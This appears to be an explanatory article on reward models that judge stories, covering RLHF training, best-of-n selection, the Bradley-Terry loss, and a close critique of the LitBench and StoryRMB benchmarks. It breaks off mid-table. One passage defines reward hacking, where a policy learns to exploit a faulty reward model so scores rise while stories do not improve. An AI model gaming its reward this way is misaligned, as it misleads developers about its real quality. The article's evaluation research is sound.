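# Reward models for story quality: how well they match human preferences

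## What is a reward model for stories, and how is its accuracy measured?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that predicts which of several texts people will prefer. A reward model for stories takes a premise (the short prompt a writer starts from) and one or more stories written for it, and predicts which story readers would like best. Developers use these predictions to train language models to write better stories, or to pick the best of several drafts. Researchers test the model on preference pairs. Each pair has two stories for the same premise, one labelled "chosen" because people preferred it and the other labelled "rejected".

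### Training and selection

Reward models in this sense come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences between answers and train a reward model on them. In the last step, the language model, now called the policy, answers many prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers use a reward model for this step because human readers could not score the answers fast enough.

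Suppose the policy writes four stories for one premise and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.5. One common algorithm, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the group's average (0.3) from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation (about 0.61), giving weights of +1.47, +0.16, −0.33 and −1.31. The update then makes the first story's wording more probable and the last story's less probable, in proportion to the weights. *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) uses this algorithm to train a story-writing model at Alibaba. Developers usually add a penalty when the policy moves too far from a frozen copy of its starting state, because a policy trained on the score alone can drift into odd text.

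In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n stories for a premise, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Of the four stories above, the reader would get the first. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses n = 16. Writing takes n times as much compute, but the language model needs no further training.

A faulty reward model does less damage in selection than in training. In selection, the reader at worst receives the weakest of n drafts, all of which the language model might have written anyway. In training, the same fault affects thousands of updates, and the language model gradually learns to produce whatever triggers the fault. The score then rises while the stories do not improve, which researchers call reward hacking.

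### Why a story has no answer key

Mathematics and programming often don't require a model of preference, because a program can compare the final answer with the known one, or run the code against tests, and return "right" or "wrong". Xia and colleagues credit much of language models' progress in these subjects to such rewards.

Stories are hard to score because a premise has many good answers and nobody can list them all. Some other prompts also have several right answers, but those can be listed. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test of general-purpose reward models, includes the instruction to name a color of the rainbow, and any answer can be checked against a list of seven colors. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (Fan, Lewis and Dauphin, 2018) prints the opening of a Reddit user's story for the premise "The Mage, the Warrior, and the Priest", in which the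 Warrior leads the way over rough ground. Another writer could begin at the Priest's funeral and write the story as a comedy, and readers might like it just as much.

Putting two texts side by side makes them easier to judge, but the judgement is still not a matter of fact. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed both. Most people can say which poem they like better, but no fact about the poems would prove them wrong.

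Researchers first tried metrics from other tasks. BLEU, from machine translation, counts the short word sequences that a generated text shares with a human reference text. ROUGE, from summarization, measures how much of the reference reappears in the generated text. Fan and colleagues rejected both for open-ended stories because their aim was "viable and novel stories", not the reproduction of one particular story. *UNION* (2020) reported that BLEU's correlation with human ratings was 0.03 on one collection of stories and 0.12 on another, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. Researchers largely gave up on word overlap for judging stories and turned to models that learn from preferences.

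### Three kinds of evaluator

Current work uses three kinds of evaluator, which differ in their input, their output, and whether they were trained for the task.

| Evaluator | Training for this task | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | Preference pairs | Premise and one story | One number |
| Generative reward model | Preference pairs, sometimes with written reasoning | Premise and two stories, marked A and B | Text: "A" or "B", with or without reasoning first |
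| LLM judge | None | Instructions, premise, and one or more stories | Text: a verdict or a rating, usually with an explanation |

A **scalar reward model** is a language model adapted to give a story a single score. The language model turns each word or word fragment of its input into a long list of numbers. The builders add a small layer that converts the list at the end of the story into a score, then train the combined model on preference pairs. In *LitBench*, a story benchmark with labels from Reddit votes, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) adjust all the weights of the combined model during this training. Papers also call these models discriminative, Bradley-Terry or sequence-classifier models.

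The model scores each story separately, so the order of the stories cannot affect the result, and the scores always put any set of stories in a consistent ranking. But the model gives no reasons for its scores, and Li and colleagues object that a single score cannot represent the several dimensions of a story's quality.

A **generative reward model** takes both stories at once and generates text that says which is better. Fein and colleagues trained two versions, one that outputs only the letter of the better story and one that writes out its reasoning first. Li and colleagues' model takes a much longer input: character profiles, the plot so far, an outline of the next segment, and two candidate continuations. It outputs an analysis of qualities such as coherence, originality and emotional engagement, followed by a verdict.

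Choosing the best story is harder with a model that compares two at a time. A scalar model needs 16 scores to choose among 16 stories. A pairwise model needs 15 comparisons in a knockout tournament, or 120 if it compares every pair. Its results may also be circular, with A over B, B over C and C over A.

An **LLM judge** is a general-purpose language model, such as GPT-4o or Claude, that receives its task in a prompt. In an influential prompt for chatbot answers, reprinted by Lambert, the judge gives a short explanation and then a verdict, may declare a tie, and is told to disregard the length and order of the answers. Such instructions do not reliably remove a preference for the first or second position, so Fein and colleagues run every pair in both orders and average the two results. A judge that always answered "A" would then be right in one order and wrong in the other, scoring 50%, the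 same as guessing.

Terminology varies. Xia and colleagues, for instance, list GPT-4o among "generative reward models" because it writes its verdicts as text. In the table, a generative reward model is one trained on preference pairs, while an LLM judge has only its prompt and its general training.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

People who compare stories say which one they prefer. They do not supply the number that a scalar model must learn to produce. The bridge is a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength r and that the probability of preferring one item to another depends only on the difference between their strengths:

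P(chosen preferred to rejected) = sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the model gives the chosen story a score of 1.2 and the rejected story 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and sigmoid(0.8) = 1 / (1 + 0.449) = 0.69, so the model assigns a 69% probability to the preference people expressed. The loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were equal, the probability would be 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If they were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training on many pairs raises the scores of chosen stories and lowers those of rejected ones, with the strongest push on pairs where the model scored the rejected story much higher.

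A generative reward model that outputs only a letter learns in nearly the same way. Its loss in standard language-model training is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct letter, so a probability of 0.69 again gives a loss of 0.37.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores in a pair, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. A score therefore means nothing by itself. Both stories in a pair share a premise, so training never directly compares stories written for different premises, and a story that scores 1.2 for one premise is not necessarily better than a story that scores 0.9 for another.

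The loss also handles disagreement among readers, in a limited way. If 69 of 100 readers prefer the first of two stories and all 100 preferences are in the training data, the average loss is lowest when the first story scores 0.8 higher than the second, so the model learns what share of readers prefers each story.

The more questionable assumption is that one scale of strength fits everybody. If readers prefer A to B 69% of the time, and B to C 69% of the time, the two differences of 0.8 add up to 1.6, and the formula implies that they prefer A to C 83% of the time. Real preferences need not fit this pattern. Lambert points out that measured preferences may not even be transitive, meaning that people may prefer A to B and B to C but C to A.

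### Pairwise and four-way accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the model picks the chosen story. For a scalar model, this is the share in which r_chosen is greater than r_rejected, whether by 0.01 or by 3. Random guessing gives 50%.

Four-way accuracy is the share of cases in which the model picks the chosen story out of four, and random guessing gives 25%. Malik and colleagues adopted this format for general-purpose reward models because the lower chance score leaves more room between weak and strong models. StoryRMB, the benchmark of Xia and colleagues, applies it to stories. A scalar model scores all four stories, and the one with the highest score counts as its pick. An LLM judge can either choose among the four directly or rate each alone, and Malik and colleagues report whichever method works better for each judge. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the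 four answers and has its judges choose directly.

Four-way accuracy and pairwise accuracy are not on the same scale, and one does not determine the other. A model that finds the chosen story among four in 66.3% of cases scores all three rejected stories below it in those cases. In the other 33.7%, it scores only zero, one or two of them below the chosen story. Its average pairwise accuracy is the average number of rejected stories scored below the chosen one, divided by three, so for a given four-way accuracy it depends on how many score below the chosen story in the cases the model misses.

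- **Lower bound.** In every missed case the chosen story comes last, behind all three rejected stories, and the count is 0. Pairwise accuracy is then 0.663 × 1 + 0.337 × 0 = 66.3%.
- **Upper bound.** In every missed case the chosen story comes second, behind a single rejected story, and the count is 2. Pairwise accuracy is then 0.663 × 1 + 0.337 × 2/3 = 88.8%.

A four-way accuracy of 66.3% is therefore compatible with any average pairwise accuracy from 66.3% to 88.8%. Conversely, a model with an average pairwise accuracy of 75% could have a four-way accuracy anywhere from 25%, the level of random guessing, to 75%.

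An extra assumption narrows the range. The Plackett-Luce model extends the Bradley-Terry formula to more than two items, and gives each item a chance of first place equal to its e^r divided by the sum of e^r over all the items. If the reward model's picks followed this rule, and the chosen story always led three equally strong rejected stories by the same amount, a four-way accuracy of 66.3% would correspond to a lead of about 1.78 and a pairwise accuracy of about 85.5%. Actual rejected stories vary in quality, so this is only a rough estimate.

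Both bounds assume a single ranking of the four stories. Scalar models always produce one, but an LLM judge that picks directly among the four may contradict its own choices when it compares the same stories in pairs, in which case the bounds may not hold.

Even a perfect conversion would only give the model's accuracy on pairs drawn from the same sets of four. A different benchmark has other stories and labels, and its rejected stories may be much closer in quality to the chosen ones. Any one of these differences can change a model's accuracy.

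## Can reader votes serve as a test of story judgement?

LitBench takes its labels from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts a premise and others reply with stories. Readers vote stories up or down without being asked to compare them. Fein and colleagues then pair two stories for the same premise and label the one with more votes as chosen. The test set has 2,480 pairs. They released the benchmark in July 2025 and presented a revised paper at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

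The forum holds more than a million stories, far more than anyone could pay experts to compare. Its voters read for pleasure, which is closer to how people normally read stories than a paid rating task is. But a vote count depends on a lot besides the story, such as when the author posted it and how many people opened the thread. Most of the work on LitBench went into discarding pairs of stories whose difference in votes such factors could explain.

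### From votes to pairs

For the test set, Fein and colleagues searched Reddit for each forum post in the older dataset of Fan and colleagues and kept the top 100 results, which gave them more than 5,000 premises. They used only stories from after January 2, 2023. The training set comes from a separate public collection of earlier stories, so no story appears in both. The cut-off date also kept the test stories out of the pretraining data of some models available in 2025. Models from 2026 are trained on text from well after 2023, so their training data may include some of these stories, possibly with their scores.

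Fein and colleagues first filter individual stories. They drop stories with fewer than 10 votes, because small counts are mostly noise. They also drop stories under 50 words, which they found too short to count as fiction, and stories over 2,048 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words), which they considered too long. The remaining test stories average 550 words, so LitBench provides no evidence about chapters or novels.

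The next filter removes near-ties by keeping only pairs where the vote gap is at least 25% of the winner's votes. Since the loser needs at least 10 votes, the winner needs at least 14.

A percentage rule is unreliable at small counts, though. Suppose two equally good stories would each get 12 votes on average and readers vote independently. Their counts would differ by four or more nearly half the time by chance alone. A result of 100 against 75 is much more reliable, because chance would produce a gap that large only about 6% of the time. Many of LitBench's losing stories have close to the minimum of 10 votes, so the labels are noisy for pairs whose winner also has few votes.

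The time rule deals with exposure. An early story has longer to collect votes, and Reddit usually shows high-scoring replies first, so an early lead tends to grow. Fein and colleagues keep a pair only if the story with more votes is also the later one. Take three stories for one premise:

| Story | Time of posting | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9:00 | 30 |
| B | 11:00 | 120 |
| C | 20:00 | 45 |

- **A and B.** B has more votes and came later, so the pair survives with B as chosen.
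- **A and C.** C has more votes and came later, and its lead of 15 is 33% of its own count. The pair survives with C as chosen. If C had finished on 38 votes, its lead would have been 21% and the pair would have gone.
- **B and C.** B has far more votes, but it had nine more hours to collect them. The pair goes, even though B is probably the story that more readers liked.

Under the time rule, the later story wins every LitBench pair, so the first story posted for a premise can never win. If late stories differ in style from early ones, perhaps because their authors took more time, a model trained on such pairs could learn to recognise late stories instead of good ones. Fein and colleagues found that models trained without the time rule do worse on the test set, but this would be expected whether the rule helps models recognise good stories or late ones.

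The last filter corrects for length. After the steps above, the longer story had won in 65.25% of pairs, so a judge that always picked the longer story would have scored higher than three of the ten LLM judges below do on the finished test. Fein and colleagues therefore sort the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length and delete pairs until longer and shorter winners are equally common at each size of difference. For example, if 300 winners were about 200 words longer than their rivals and 180 were about 200 words shorter, they would delete 120 of the 300. Always picking the longer story then scores 50%.

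Length may still matter to quality. Readers may well prefer a fuller story, and the balanced test gives a model no credit for predicting that preference. But a reward model that favors length is easy to exploit in training, since any policy can learn to write more, so it makes sense to accept a test that discards some real information about quality.

The 2,480 pairs contain 3,543 different stories, so many stories appear more than once. Pairs that share a story are not independent, so the test provides somewhat less information than its size suggests.

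### How well LLM judges predict the votes

A judge's accuracy depends on the wording of its prompt, so Fein and colleagues wrote six. Three ask which story is better. One lists imagery, tension, pattern, energy and insight as criteria, another has a different list that includes originality and emotional impact, and the third lists none. The other three ask the judge to predict which story got more upvotes on Reddit. For each family of models, they tested the prompts on a mid-sized member with 500 training pairs, then used the most accurate prompt for the whole family. They also tried software that optimizes prompts automatically, but it produced worse ones.

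The paper does not name the winning prompt for each family, which makes the scores harder to interpret. A judge asked to pick the better story may be right even when it disagrees with Reddit's votes, whereas a judge asked to predict upvotes is wrong whenever it disagrees with them, because the labels record upvotes.

Each score below is the average over both answer orders:

| LLM judge | LitBench accuracy |
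|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.2% |
| o4-mini | 70.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 63.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1% |

All ten models date from mid-2024 to spring 2025. With 2,480 pairs, sampling error is nearly two points either way, so I would not read anything into the order of the four models between 70% and 71%. The 15-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B is real. Small models do only a little better than guessing, and the large ones agree with the votes on seven pairs in ten. Reward models trained on LitBench's training pairs reach 78%.

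Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report newer scores for six public reward models on LitBench and six other tests, most of which cover general assistant tasks. The scores appear in their paper on *EnGRICH*, a method for training generative reward models on written human critiques.

| Reward model | LitBench accuracy | Average over all seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| UltraRM-13B | 69.8% | 63.8% |
| RM-R1-14B | 65.1% | 69.8% |
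| UniRRM-14B | 63.1% | 71.2% |
| GRAM-R²-3B | 62.6% | 63.8% |
| GRAM-Qwen3-4B | 62.2% | 65.7% |
| CE-RM-4B | 57.4% | 66.1% |

UltraRM-13B has the lowest average, by a small margin, but comes first on LitBench by almost five points, while UniRRM-14B has the best average and comes third. Being good at judging assistants' answers in general does not seem to make a model good at predicting story votes, though six models are too few for a firm conclusion.

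The same table has scores for two general-purpose models without further training. Gemma 3 12B gets 67.0%, close to the 65.7% that Fein and colleagues measured. The two groups worked separately, so this agreement is reassuring about the test. Qwen3-4B gets 62.8%, slightly more than the older and larger Qwen 2.5 7B in the first table. After training with the EnGRICH method on a mixture that includes LitBench's training pairs, Gemma reaches 69.6% and Qwen3-4B reaches 65.7%.

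None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, and neither paper covers the largest models of 2026. The 73.1% score comes from one early-2025 judge, and a current frontier model could well do better.

### An earlier test from the same votes

*StoryER* (Chen, Vo and colleagues, 2022) used this forum's votes before LitBench did. The researchers collected 193,842 stories posted before March 2020. They removed those from the last few months, which had not had time to gather votes, and kept stories of 200 to 800 words. They then paired stories with at least 50 upvotes against stories for the same premise with 0 or fewer. This gave 116,971 pairs, of which they set aside 22,887 for testing.

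Their scalar reward model picked the upvoted story in 73.9% of test pairs when it was also trained to rate and comment on aspects of a story, such as its opening and its characters, and in 71.1% when it was trained on the votes alone. The automatic story metrics of the time did much worse. UNION, which learned to tell human stories from deliberately damaged ones, scored 48.7%, no better than guessing. It measures coherence, and most human-written stories are coherent whether or not they are popular.

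StoryER's pairs have a much wider vote gap than LitBench's, which should make them easier to judge. But a Reddit reply starts with a score of 1, so a single downvote can put a story at 0. LitBench's 10-vote minimum rules out labels that rest on one vote. StoryER also has no rule about posting time and doesn't balance length, and its upvoted test stories average 488 words against 455 for the others. The 73.9% on StoryER is therefore not comparable with the 78% on LitBench.

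StoryER adds a direct check on the votes. Chen and colleagues had eight paid raters score 100 highly upvoted and 100 poorly upvoted stories from 1 to 5. The highly upvoted stories scored higher on average, which is good evidence that a large difference in votes reflects something other readers can see in the text. But the check covers only the extremes, and many LitBench pairs are much closer in votes than 50 against none.

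### What the votes measure

Reddit upvotes seem to reflect real enjoyment of the text by an audience with particular tastes. The evidence that they reflect enjoyment is stronger than one might expect.

The best evidence comes from *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which trained Llama 3.1 8B to predict the upvotes of r/WritingPrompts stories from their text. The model reached an AUC of 0.79, meaning that it scores a random highly voted story above a random poorly voted one 79% of the time. Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

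They then looked for spurious cues, features that predict votes but don't reflect story quality. For instance, a horror premise might attract both more first-person stories and more upvotes. Correcting for 70 such cues lowered the AUC by 0.05, and they estimate that correcting for more would not lower it below 0.73. The model therefore keeps about four fifths of its advantage over guessing.

How reassuring this is depends on what counts as spurious. Spangher and colleagues use statistical tests and then ask a language model whether each feature measures quality or only the circumstances of the post. The correction removes the effects of topic and the circumstances of posting but leaves the forum's taste in place. A fondness for a certain kind of joke, for example, would probably count as quality.

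In the EACL version of their paper, Fein and colleagues tried to describe that taste. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between chosen and rejected stories. This small network breaks a text's numerical representation into a few features, which a language model then described in words. A linear model using 32 of these features predicted the chosen story in 61.2% of held-out pairs. Detailed inner thoughts, commentary on the story itself, witty or darkly humorous dialogue and warm family scenes counted in a story's favor. Long passages of world-building counted against it.

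Fein and colleagues take this as a sign that the votes capture aspects of writing quality, and some of the features do resemble a writing teacher's advice. The support is limited, because 61.2% is 11 points above guessing, while their best reward model is 28 points above, so the named features account for roughly 40% of what a model can learn from the pairs. The feature with the largest weight is sustained first-person narration, which counts heavily against a story. It is hard to see that as a matter of quality when so much admired fiction is written that way.

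Voters' taste may be generally hard to put into words. Spangher and colleagues had language models rate stories on up to 144 written criteria, such as whether small tensions keep the reader turning pages, and predicted the votes from those ratings alone. They got an AUC of 0.665, which kept 57% of the full model's advantage over guessing. For curated best-of lists, the written criteria did no worse than the full model. So what a crowd upvotes is harder to describe than what curators select, and an LLM judge with a list of criteria in its prompt probably misses part of what voters like.

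Humor is the clearest example of a taste that suits the forum. Fein and colleagues read 50 pairs closely and found that winners often had a twist, clever wordplay or a surprising joke, while losers felt dry or confusing. One premise was for a story of at most 50 words with a twist ending. In the winning story, a singer bows to applause, then reaches for the shampoo, revealing that she is in the shower. In the losing story, Satan finally defeats God, and the last line reveals the white room of an asylum. Both have a twist, and voters preferred the funny one. That preference is reasonable, but people scrolling through a forum may want a quick payoff more than readers of a short-story collection do. A policy trained on these votes would probably learn to supply a quick payoff whether or not it suited the premise.

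Scores from Chen and colleagues' model suggest that forum votes reflect a local standard. The model, which learned to rank forum stories, gives each story a score between 0 and 1. The highly upvoted stories among their 200 averaged 0.69 and the poorly upvoted ones 0.35. Professional fiction scored below even the poorly upvoted stories, with averages of 0.29 for passages from published books, 0.32 for children's books and 0.23 for fairy tales. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the change in writing style. They warn against using the scores outside the forum or to compare stories written for different premises, because fantastical premises attract more votes whatever the quality of the story.

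Readers sometimes vote for reasons that have little to do with the story. The July 2025 version of the LitBench paper cites social network research that traces upvoting partly to personal and social motives, including altruism and the wish to express one's individuality. These motives mostly add noise if they affect all stories alike. An author's reputation is a bigger problem because a popular regular gets extra votes on every story, and none of LitBench's filters accounts for who wrote what. Fein and colleagues list reputation among the limitations of their data.

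Anyone with a Reddit account can vote, so *UniCreative* (2026) is wrong to describe LitBench's labels as "expert-annotated". In July 2025 Fein and colleagues noted that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and wrote that the benchmark reflects the consensus of these groups. The EACL version of their paper omits this. The figures describe Reddit as a whole, and readers of a fiction forum may differ from the average user, so the direction of any bias is uncertain. Voters are still a self-selected group, and the labels average over their disagreements.

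In the EACL version, Fein and colleagues also tested how far the votes carry over to other judgements by running their best LitBench-trained model on five collections of writing preferences, which mostly concern AI-generated text and edits to it. The model scored 66.8% on one collection, which tests imitation of a writer's style, and between 47% and 54% on the other four, which is close to chance. Unlike LitBench, these collections compare drafts of a passage instead of whole stories, and much of their text is machine-generated, so the low scores can't be attributed to the votes alone. The results do mean that a high LitBench score is no evidence that a model can tell a good edit from a bad one.

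## How was StoryRMB built, and how far do its labels record human judgement?

LitBench's stories come from a forum where people write for each other, but in training and best-of-n selection a reward model has to compare machine-written stories. Xia and colleagues built StoryRMB mainly from machine-written stories and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. It has 1,133 cases, each with a premise and four stories, one chosen and three rejected.

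Xia and colleagues wrongly call StoryRMB the first benchmark for assessing reward models on story preferences. Their own review of earlier work credits LitBench as the first standardized benchmark for preferences in creative writing, and Chen and colleagues had already tested a reward model on pairs of forum stories in 2022. Fein and colleagues are slightly more careful and call LitBench the first "reliable" benchmark. Unlike both earlier tests, StoryRMB offers a choice among several stories by recent language models.

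### Premises and candidate stories

The premises come from two sources. For 624 of them, Xia and colleagues started from themes in literature and film, such as political power, memory and moral dilemmas, and wrote short seeds around a conflict or reversal. In one seed, a philosopher discovers that their life's work rests on a fabricated premise. The researchers then added characters and settings, placing the philosopher in a university town in 19th-century Europe. A language model reworded the premises in several styles, and the researchers removed illogical, repetitive and culturally sensitive ones by hand.

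The other 600 premises come from the forum dataset of Fan and colleagues. Each has a story that a forum user wrote for it.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and Qwen-Long wrote the machine stories. Each premise has four candidate stories. For a machine-made premise, each model wrote one. For a forum premise, three of the models wrote one each and the forum user wrote the fourth.

For the forum premises, models were prompted to write immersive literary fiction with quiet reflection and sensory detail, as if by "a thoughtful novelist, not an AI". Forum writers had no such instructions, and the LitBench evidence suggests that their readers like jokes and twists. A judge who compares a forum story with three machine stories is therefore probably choosing between genres as well as levels of skill.

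Length may also reveal which story is human. StoryRMB's texts average 3,011 words, apparently per story, while LitBench's forum stories average 550. If StoryRMB's forum stories are about as short as LitBench's, a model could usually find the human story by picking the shortest one. Xia and colleagues do not report the length of the human stories separately, and unlike LitBench, they did not balance length.

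### How four LLMs ranked the stories

Four other LLMs (GLM-4.5, Qwen2.5-Max, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1) then scored each machine story on creativity, coherence, fluency, characterization and relevance to the premise, and gave it an overall score. Sorting the stories by each LLM's overall scores gives four rankings per premise.

Xia and colleagues measured how well the rankings agree with Kendall's tau, a statistic that compares two rankings pair by pair. Four stories form six pairs. Let N_c be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and N_d the number that they put in opposite orders:

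tau = (N_c − N_d) / 6

Suppose one LLM ranks the stories W, X, Y, Z from best to worst and another ranks them X, W, Y, Z. They agree on the order of five of the six pairs and disagree only on W and X, so tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. Tau ranges from −1 for exactly reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

For each premise, Xia and colleagues average tau across the six pairs formed by the four LLM judges. If the average is below 0.6, they treat this as strong disagreement and have people rank the stories. Otherwise they keep the LLMs' ranking and have people check it. They describe the 0.6 threshold, which corresponds to agreement on 80% of story pairs, as a rule of thumb.

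An average tau of at least 0.6 requires the four LLMs to be unanimous on at least four of the six pairs of stories. Each of the six pairs of LLMs is compared on each pair of stories, which makes 36 comparisons, and with D conflicts among them the average tau is 1 − 2D/36. The threshold therefore allows at most 7 conflicts. A 3–1 split on a pair of stories produces three conflicts and a 2–2 split produces four, so two splits pass unless both are 2–2, which makes 8 conflicts. Three splits always fail because they produce at least 9.

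That is a strict test of the whole ranking, but the benchmark uses only the first place. Two invented cases show the difference:

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | W, X, Y, Z | W, X, Y, Z |
| Judge 2 | W, X, Y, Z | W, X, Y, Z |
| Judge 3 | X, W, Y, Z | W, X, Y, Z |
| Judge 4 | X, W, Y, Z | W, Z, Y, X |
| Average tau | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Treatment | Keep the LLM ranking and check it | People rank the stories |

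The judges in case 1 are evenly divided over which story is best, but the case counts as agreement. Case 2 counts as strong disagreement even though all four judges put W first.

Xia and colleagues say that a majority vote settles the ranking when the judges pass the test, but their appendix shows that they average the four overall scores. Under averaging, X would rank above W in case 1 if judges 3 and 4 scored X far ahead of W while the other two scored W only slightly ahead of X.

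### Where the 1,133 labels come from

| Source of the label | Cases | Share | Candidates | If annotators are unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human story presumed best, annotators confirm | 509 | 45% | 1 human, 3 machine | Case dropped |
| LLM ranking, annotators check | 394 | 35% | 4 machine | LLM ranking stays |
| Annotators rank the stories | 230 | 20% | 4 machine | Not stated |

So people chose the best story without a proposed answer in only a fifth of the cases. In the rest, they approved an answer that came from an assumption or a group of LLMs.

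Xia and colleagues give inconsistent figures. Another part of their appendix lists 533 machine-made premises and 600 forum premises, which also add up to 1,133. That machine-made count is 91 lower than the 624 in the main text, and 91 is the number of forum cases they dropped because annotators were unsure. Presumably someone subtracted the 91 from the wrong group. The table's figures are more credible because 394 and 230 add up to 624. The introduction mentions human stories for only about 250 premises, which fits neither version, and names Grok 3 as a writer where the main text names Grok 4.

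The annotators were students of English who held bachelor's degrees. After every 50 cases, someone reviewed a random sample of their work. Xia and colleagues do not report how many annotators read each case or how often two annotators agreed. They spent about $10,000 on annotation, including software. If the stories average 3,000 words, one person would need about 50 minutes to read the four stories in a case and about 950 hours to read all 1,133 cases. Unless wages were low, that budget did not pay for several readers per case.

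### Is the human story really the best of the four?

In the 509 human-story cases, Xia and colleagues initially assumed that the human story was better than the three machine stories. They removed forum stories of under 100 words and cited the dataset's "strict quality control" for the rest. Forum stories vary more than that suggests. Chen and colleagues' test data from the same forum contain 8,132 stories with a score of zero or less, about twice as many as the 3,906 with at least 50 upvotes. Xia and colleagues mention no minimum number of votes for the human stories in StoryRMB.

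The annotators were then asked only whether the human story was the best, so they had to know which story was human and did not judge blind. They were unsure about 91 of the 600 cases, and the other 509 went into the benchmark. The paper reports no case in which they rejected the human story outright. Taken at face value, this means they judged forum users' stories better than those of three strong language models 85% of the time and never clearly worse.

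That would be a surprising result, because such comparisons depend heavily on who writes and who judges. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) lists six studies that compare human and machine writing. Machine texts won in the two studies with ordinary readers, and human texts won in the two where literary experts compared machine texts with the work of professional writers. The result was about even in the study where writing students judged stories by writing students. That study is the closest to StoryRMB, where amateurs wrote the human stories and English students judged them. The machine stories in those studies mostly came from older models, which makes an 85% win for forum users in 2025 look even less likely.

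*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared how 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 other college-educated readers judged the same human and AI excerpts. When the AI had only a prompt to work from, the two groups had opposite preferences. The trained readers' odds of preferring the AI writing were about an eighth of their odds of preferring the human writing, while the other readers favored the AI with odds of 1.82 to 1. The other readers also hardly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.08 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.41 for the trained readers.

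The labels in the 509 cases may be right for some readers, but they can't show that readers in general would choose the human story, because the annotators came from one fairly narrow group and knew which answer the researchers expected.

### How much could annotators change the LLM rankings?

In the 394 consensus cases, annotators saw the premise and the stories in the LLMs' order, and checked whether the higher-ranked stories were better. If they couldn't decide, the LLMs' order stood. Xia and colleagues report that checking took about 30% less time than full annotation, but they don't report how often annotators overturned a ranking.

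People who review an LLM's suggestions tend to accept them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers assign themes to quotes from community conversations, with five workers per quote. When workers didn't see GPT-4's suggestions, the majority for each quote chose only 40% of the themes it had suggested. When other workers saw the suggestions first, the majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the interface displayed them. GPT-4's measured F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed and wrongly added themes, also rose from 0.47 to 0.79.

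The effect can also favor models that had no part in the labelling. In an experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, a Llama model scored 0.44 against unaided human labels and 0.62 against GPT-4's labels. An LLM judge may likewise score higher on StoryRMB because other LLMs proposed labels. But the experiment had crowdworkers label themes, and Schroeder and colleagues note that people with expertise may be less swayed by suggestions. English students ranking stories could fall anywhere between crowdworkers and experts in how well they resist suggestions.

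The agreement of four LLMs is also weaker evidence than it looks, because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using the majority choice of 100 people as the correct answer. When all nine LLMs agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors had been independent.

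Kohli converts this overlap into an effective number of independent votes, k / (1 + (k − 1)c), where k is the number of judges and c is the average correlation between their errors. The nine judges had a correlation of 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 votes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 votes. With these two correlations, StoryRMB's four judges would be worth between 1.8 and 2.5 votes. Neither paper measured errors on stories, though Kohli got a similar figure for general preference pairs. Judges' errors may well overlap more on stories, because there is no answer key to correct a taste the judges share.

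### What "creativity accuracy" means

Xia and colleagues report accuracy separately for creativity, coherence, fluency, characterization and relevance. Each figure covers a different set of cases, but the reward model's task is always to pick the best story overall, so the figures do not show how well it judges each of these qualities.

The LLMs' scores determine which set a case belongs to. Suppose they scored one case as follows, out of 10:

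| Dimension | Chosen story | Rejected stories | Lead over their average | Lead over the best of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 9 | 8, 6, 6 | 2.33 | 1 |
| Coherence | 9 | 7, 7, 7 | 2.00 | 2 |
| Fluency | 8 | 8, 8, 7 | 0.33 | 0 |

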